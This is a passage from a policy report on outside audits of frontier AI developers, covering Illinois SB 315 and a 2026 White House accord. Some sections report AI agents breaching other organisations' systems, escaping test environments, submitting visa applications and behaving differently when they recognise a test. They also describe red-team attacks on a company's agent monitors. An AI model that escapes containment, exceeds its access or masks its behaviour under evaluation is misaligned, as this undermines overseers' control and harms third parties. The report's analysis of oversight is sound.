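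An AAL-3 auditor would accept still fewer assumptions, and an AAL-4 auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. To show that a company has no secret training run, the auditor would have to account for all the computing power it uses, including chips it rents elsewhere. Proving that customers are using the model that was tested would require tamper-proof records from the machines that run it. The company would also have to allow these checks without exposing its secrets or its customers' data.

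Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund this research, and the leading companies to try AAL-3 methods early. Until these methods exist, even an honest auditor working on site can be misled about what happens elsewhere.

### The limits of the tests

Deeper access does not help much if the test measures the wrong thing. Eric Syphard, head of AI at Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations measure only performance. They omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request.

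Tests also become too easy. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. It also misread some subtle instructions and made poor choices in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but could not determine the upper limit of its abilities from these tasks.

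Three months later, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own on Mythos 5.1. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and on its own earlier research. When evaluators run out of hard tests, they have to rely more on what the developer tells them, and higher assurance levels are supposed to reduce that dependence.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who they thought was asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously and reason for longer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. According to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, newer models no longer do, so evaluators have lost one of the easiest ways to detect this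 recognition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Chiodo proposes sampling models' behaviour where nothing signals a test. Steinhardt objects that a sample of ordinary conversations cannot reveal problems before they happen. An evaluator probably needs both artificial tests and samples of real use, because only artificial tests can safely explore a rare disaster, and their results have to be compared with real use to see whether the behaviour was typical.

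Even a sound evaluation soon goes out of date. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5 only 12 weeks before its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture periodically, check again after a major release or incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between.

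Testing before public release can also come too late, because employees may use a model for months before customers do. METR has therefore begun to test companies' internal defences. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the risks from their internal use of AI.

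### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

In September 2026 Curi reported that critics were attacking people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many people in the movement regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity. Some White House officials and AI executives also considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

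These complaints point to opposite biases, since someone convinced that AI could end humanity might exaggerate its dangers, while someone with friends at a developer might play them down. There is solid evidence of personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work for METR.

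METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating their models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. He adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Edwards calls embedding evaluators in AI companies "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

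METR's later findings are evidence against the charge that it simply protects Anthropic. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR said publicly that the company might have crossed its own warning threshold. This does not show what a stricter evaluator would have said, and it does not answer his point about authority. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal and many outsiders who are more independent but see less. Developers could support both, and have outsiders repeat any of the embedded team's tests that do not require secrets.

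A dispute at OpenAI concerned employees who talk to evaluators. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

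The three rejected this account and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the researchers disclosed something they should have kept secret. But an auditor learns little from interviewing staff who fear for their jobs. Developers and evaluators could reduce that fear by agreeing in writing which employees may speak to the evaluator, which subjects are off limits, and who decides doubtful cases before anyone faces dismissal.

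## 2026: American states and the White House call for outside auditors

In 2025 California and New York passed laws that make large frontier developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Neither law requires an outsider to check whether a company follows its framework. Illinois added that requirement in July 2026, and in September the White House obtained a voluntary promise of outside audits from six companies.

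The Illinois law, SB 315, borrows many of its core duties from the California and New York laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). All three apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists some differences. New York covers a model only if its training compute cost more than $100 million, and it sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people killed or seriously hurt, compared with 50 in California and Illinois. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours.

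Illinois's SB 315 had stalled in April 2025. Senators revived it in May 2026, adopted four amendments and passed it 52 to 5, and the House approved it 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, although the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers.

### Which companies and dangers the Illinois law covers

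The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later training counts towards the total, so a general-purpose model first trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then improved with another 3 × 10²⁵ meets the definition.

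Only "large frontier developers" have to hire an auditor. These are frontier developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with ample funding but little revenue could train an equally powerful model without an audit, though it would still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model.

The Act covers catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyber attack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. If the hospital triage tool from earlier sections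 ran on such a model and misjudged hundreds of patients one at a time, this audit would not cover those errors.

### What the auditor checks

The developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duties. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, how it protects model weights from theft, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from its internal use of a model.

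The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends how to ensure compliance. In the report, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out the framework and given them enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

The duty to report incidents is in Section 15, outside the audit's scope. An auditor would look at the framework's procedure for recognising and handling incidents, but the Act does not require the auditor to check that the state received a report of each one within 72 hours.

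The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no copies or notes. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or queries to the model, so an auditor who wants either may have to argue that the audit requires it.

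Employees may hesitate to talk to the outside auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor. The dispute over October's dismissals at OpenAI suggests that this omission could matter. SB 315 also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect people who disclose violations in good faith, and this may fill part of the gap.

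### Who may be the auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, although frontier AI does not yet have agreed standards as financial auditing does. The Act creates no accreditation scheme or list of approved firms, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is qualified.

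The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules should stop an auditor from owning the developer's shares and a developer from paying extra for a clean report. They might not stop a firm from auditing controls it helped to design, because the Act does not define "financial interest" and a past consulting contract might not count. The developer still chooses and pays its auditor, and it may keep the same one indefinitely. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has much the same incentive to report favorably as the auditors in Gujarat had under the old rules.

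The Act collects a levy from large developers, who must share the state's costs of administering the Act. The money goes to the state agency, and none of it pays for auditors whom the companies did not choose.

### Publication, penalties and dates

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove material where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic suggests that a published copy might contain little.

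Even the state may see only a redacted report. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, can ask for access, as can the attorney general, but the company may make the same kinds of redaction for them. The Act does not clearly give officials the right to demand an unredacted report, although legislators evidently expected them to obtain some, since another clause exempts any in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

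Only the Illinois attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that has to be audited, the first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent. A company in Illinois can be fined for breaking its own framework, and the audit report would help to prove the breach, but a poor audit result is not itself a violation.

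The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing an annual disclosure statement. The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028. Each large developer must retain an auditor from then, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so the public might not see the first reports until well into 2028 or later.

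### Following a framework and having a good one

Suppose two developers want to show that their models will not help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Company A promises in its framework to have experts make 500 attempts to get such help from each model, and to release the model only if no more than 1 per cent of the attempts succeed. Company B promises in its framework to test for biological risk and have a senior manager consider the results.

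Company A is in a hurry and makes only 450 attempts, while Company B makes 40. No attempt succeeds at either company, and a senior manager at B approves the release. An auditor who checks compliance must record that A broke its own rule, and may decide that the deviation was material. B gets a clean report because it did everything it promised.

But A has far better evidence of safety. If its attempts were representative, 450 failures in a row make it unlikely that the true success rate is above about 0.7 per cent. With only 40 attempts, the rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. Yet only A risks a fine. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, or to replace a demanding promise with an easier one, which they may do at any time if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

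An audit of adequacy would examine whether 40 attempts are enough, whether the testers were skilled enough and whether 1 per cent is an acceptable limit. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report was partly an audit of this kind, but the Illinois Act does not require one. A framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, but no clause requires the auditor to judge whether the resulting thresholds are safe.

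There is a reasonable argument for the narrower audit. Auditors can check a company's records to see whether it made 500 attempts, but they have no agreed standard for how many it should make. An auditor who ruled on adequacy would in effect be setting public policy while being paid by the company. The frameworks are also public, so outside experts can criticise a weak one, and it helps them to know that the company follows it. However, readers could mistake a clean report for a judgement that the framework is adequate, a problem that the first Digital Services Act audits also had.

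### Standards, registers and licences

Other state measures address who is qualified to do this work. California's SB 813 concerns standards for independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems or their developers. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, and Virginia's HB 797 concerns a study of licensing.

A register shows customers which firms are in the business, but it improves quality only if it keeps incompetent firms out or removes those that do bad work. A licensing requirement can exclude incompetent firms if the state can write a fair test of competence. Britain's reluctance to accredit assurance firms is a reason to study licensing before imposing it. Any of these three tools could make the Illinois requirement of "demonstrated competence" easier to enforce, because the attorney general would have something to compare an auditor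 with.

### The incidents of 2026

The White House acted after a series of incidents in which AI agents entered other organisations' computer systems. In the best known, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other parties' systems without authorisation. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had gone beyond its test environment.

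These incidents mattered more for the White House than for Illinois. The Illinois legislature had passed its bill by the end of May, before Meta's disclosure in August and one of Anthropic's in September.

Some of the failures appear to have been organisational. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. Testing a model's abilities would not reveal that kind of failure. An auditor might find it by tracing a written warning through the company to see who received it and what they did.

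### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the term the administration now uses for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which a later White House statement lists as SpaceX.

The accord calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to have four layers of control that work together. In the first layer, the company monitors the model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and watches for risks from cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. If an agent tries to leave its test environment, for example, the company's software should detect and block the attempt.

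The second layer is an internal team that checks that the monitoring works and that the company repairs what it finds. The team might stage 100 escapes and discover that the software misses 20. The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, perhaps by staging escapes that the internal team did not think of. The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

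The accord requires more than Illinois does in one respect, because the outside auditor has to judge whether the controls work, not only whether the company follows its own framework. A developer whose monitoring software was installed as promised but missed most escapes should fail the audit. But the accord sets no limit on how many escapes a working control may miss, and each company designs the controls its auditor will assess.

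In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman describes other gaps in the accord. It does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the auditors' work. She also points out that experts in model behaviour and experts in company controls each lack some of the other's skills. Although Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from many of these rules, the accord does have the gaps she describes.

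### A task force and five deadlines

A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

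The accord itself set no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed on five, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

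The order of these steps is awkward because the companies must hire auditors a month before they have to set the minimum standards they will be audited against. An auditor that starts early could help improve the standards, but would then be assessing rules it had helped write. Having one firm advise on the standards and another audit against them would be safer, though it would take more experts.

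The auditor's task has also become less clear. The accord's auditor assesses whether controls work. According to the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is continuous work that an auditor normally examines, so an outsider who runs it cannot also give an independent opinion on it.

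The Illinois law and the accord compare as follows:

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Companies | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | The six signatories |
| What the auditor judges | Compliance with Section 10, including the company's own framework | Whether the company's controls work |
| Auditor's qualifications | Demonstrated competence and access to frontier safety experts | Not defined |
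| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest in each other; no fee that depends on the result | "Independent", without a definition |
| Who gets the report | Company, state and public, with redactions | Board committee |
| When the auditor starts | From January 2028 | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | None |

### Who might get the work

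The Reuters report on the December meeting, published in the Jerusalem Post, does not name an auditor hired by any of the six companies. The companies had four weeks left to find one, with very few auditors to choose from.

Some companies could point to evaluators they already work with, such as Accenture and METR in Anthropic's case. It is unclear whether METR would count, because it does not take money from AI companies and so is hard to "hire" in the usual sense. It also examines selected questions and has not committed to assessing all of a company's controls.

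In September, Curi found that AI companies and the White House had not settled on who should do the audits. Musk had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. The laboratories would have the expertise, but they would also have a stake in the result and would learn a competitor's valuable secrets. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack. An engineer like him might spot technical faults that an accountant would miss, but auditing six companies' controls is a job for teams with a documented procedure.

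OpenAI had meanwhile proposed a voluntary system for publicly reporting incidents, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases. Auditors could compare the company's account of an incident with its logs, but this would not show how many incidents the company had failed to notice.

### Pledges, state laws and a single federal rule

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors about three months after signing the accord, while Illinois gave them almost 18 months. A pledge is also easier to revise when a test becomes obsolete. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and can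 restrain their own models if they consider the danger so serious. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

But a company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. Duball notes that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told Curi that companies' disclosures were useful but depended only on their goodwill. Competition makes goodwill less reliable, since a company that delays a model while its auditor investigates may lose customers to a competitor that does not wait.

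Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the harm. Lawsuits have begun without any new audit law. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and the outcome may affect how much developers value audits. A careful audit could help a company defend itself in court, but an audit whose findings the company had ignored would help the plaintiffs. A company that fears this might ask for a narrow audit.

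Part of the case for state mandates is that there is no federal one. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said it was meant to put safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

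Levi and colleagues instead describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The differences look manageable for now. A company can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within the shortest deadline. The audit is the main additional burden, and a company needs only one unless another state demands a different kind. Compliance could quickly become harder if ten states each wrote their own rules for auditors. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028. The auditors hired under the accord could carry it out, giving both sides some practice before a failure could lead to a fine.

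A single federal rule would prevent conflicting state requirements and could draw on the government's classified tests, including those under the June executive order. One qualified body could also oversee the auditors, which would be easier than finding enough experts for every state. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint depends on measurements and definitions that do not exist. The blueprint attaches duties to "severe risk" without defining the term, and leaves the government's testing centre, CAISI, to develop methods later with the companies it would measure. The institute compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident.

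The same objection applies to any federal bill that requires independent verification. Congress can order a company to hire a verifier, but somebody still has to specify what the verifier must establish. Agreement on that seemed far off in September, when Trump still opposed federal legislation and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive". Johnson also said technology had overtaken the solutions in an earlier report by the House AI task force.

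Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own requirements. To qualify, the federal rule must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and its requirements for incident reports and independent audits must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal audit must also cover incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not clearly do. The accord would probably not qualify, because it asks companies to have audits but does not require them.

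The White House has instead proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a summary in the AGORA database of AI policies. If Congress adopted the framework without an audit requirement, it could remove the Illinois mandate before the first audit took place, leaving American developers with only the accord's voluntary audits.
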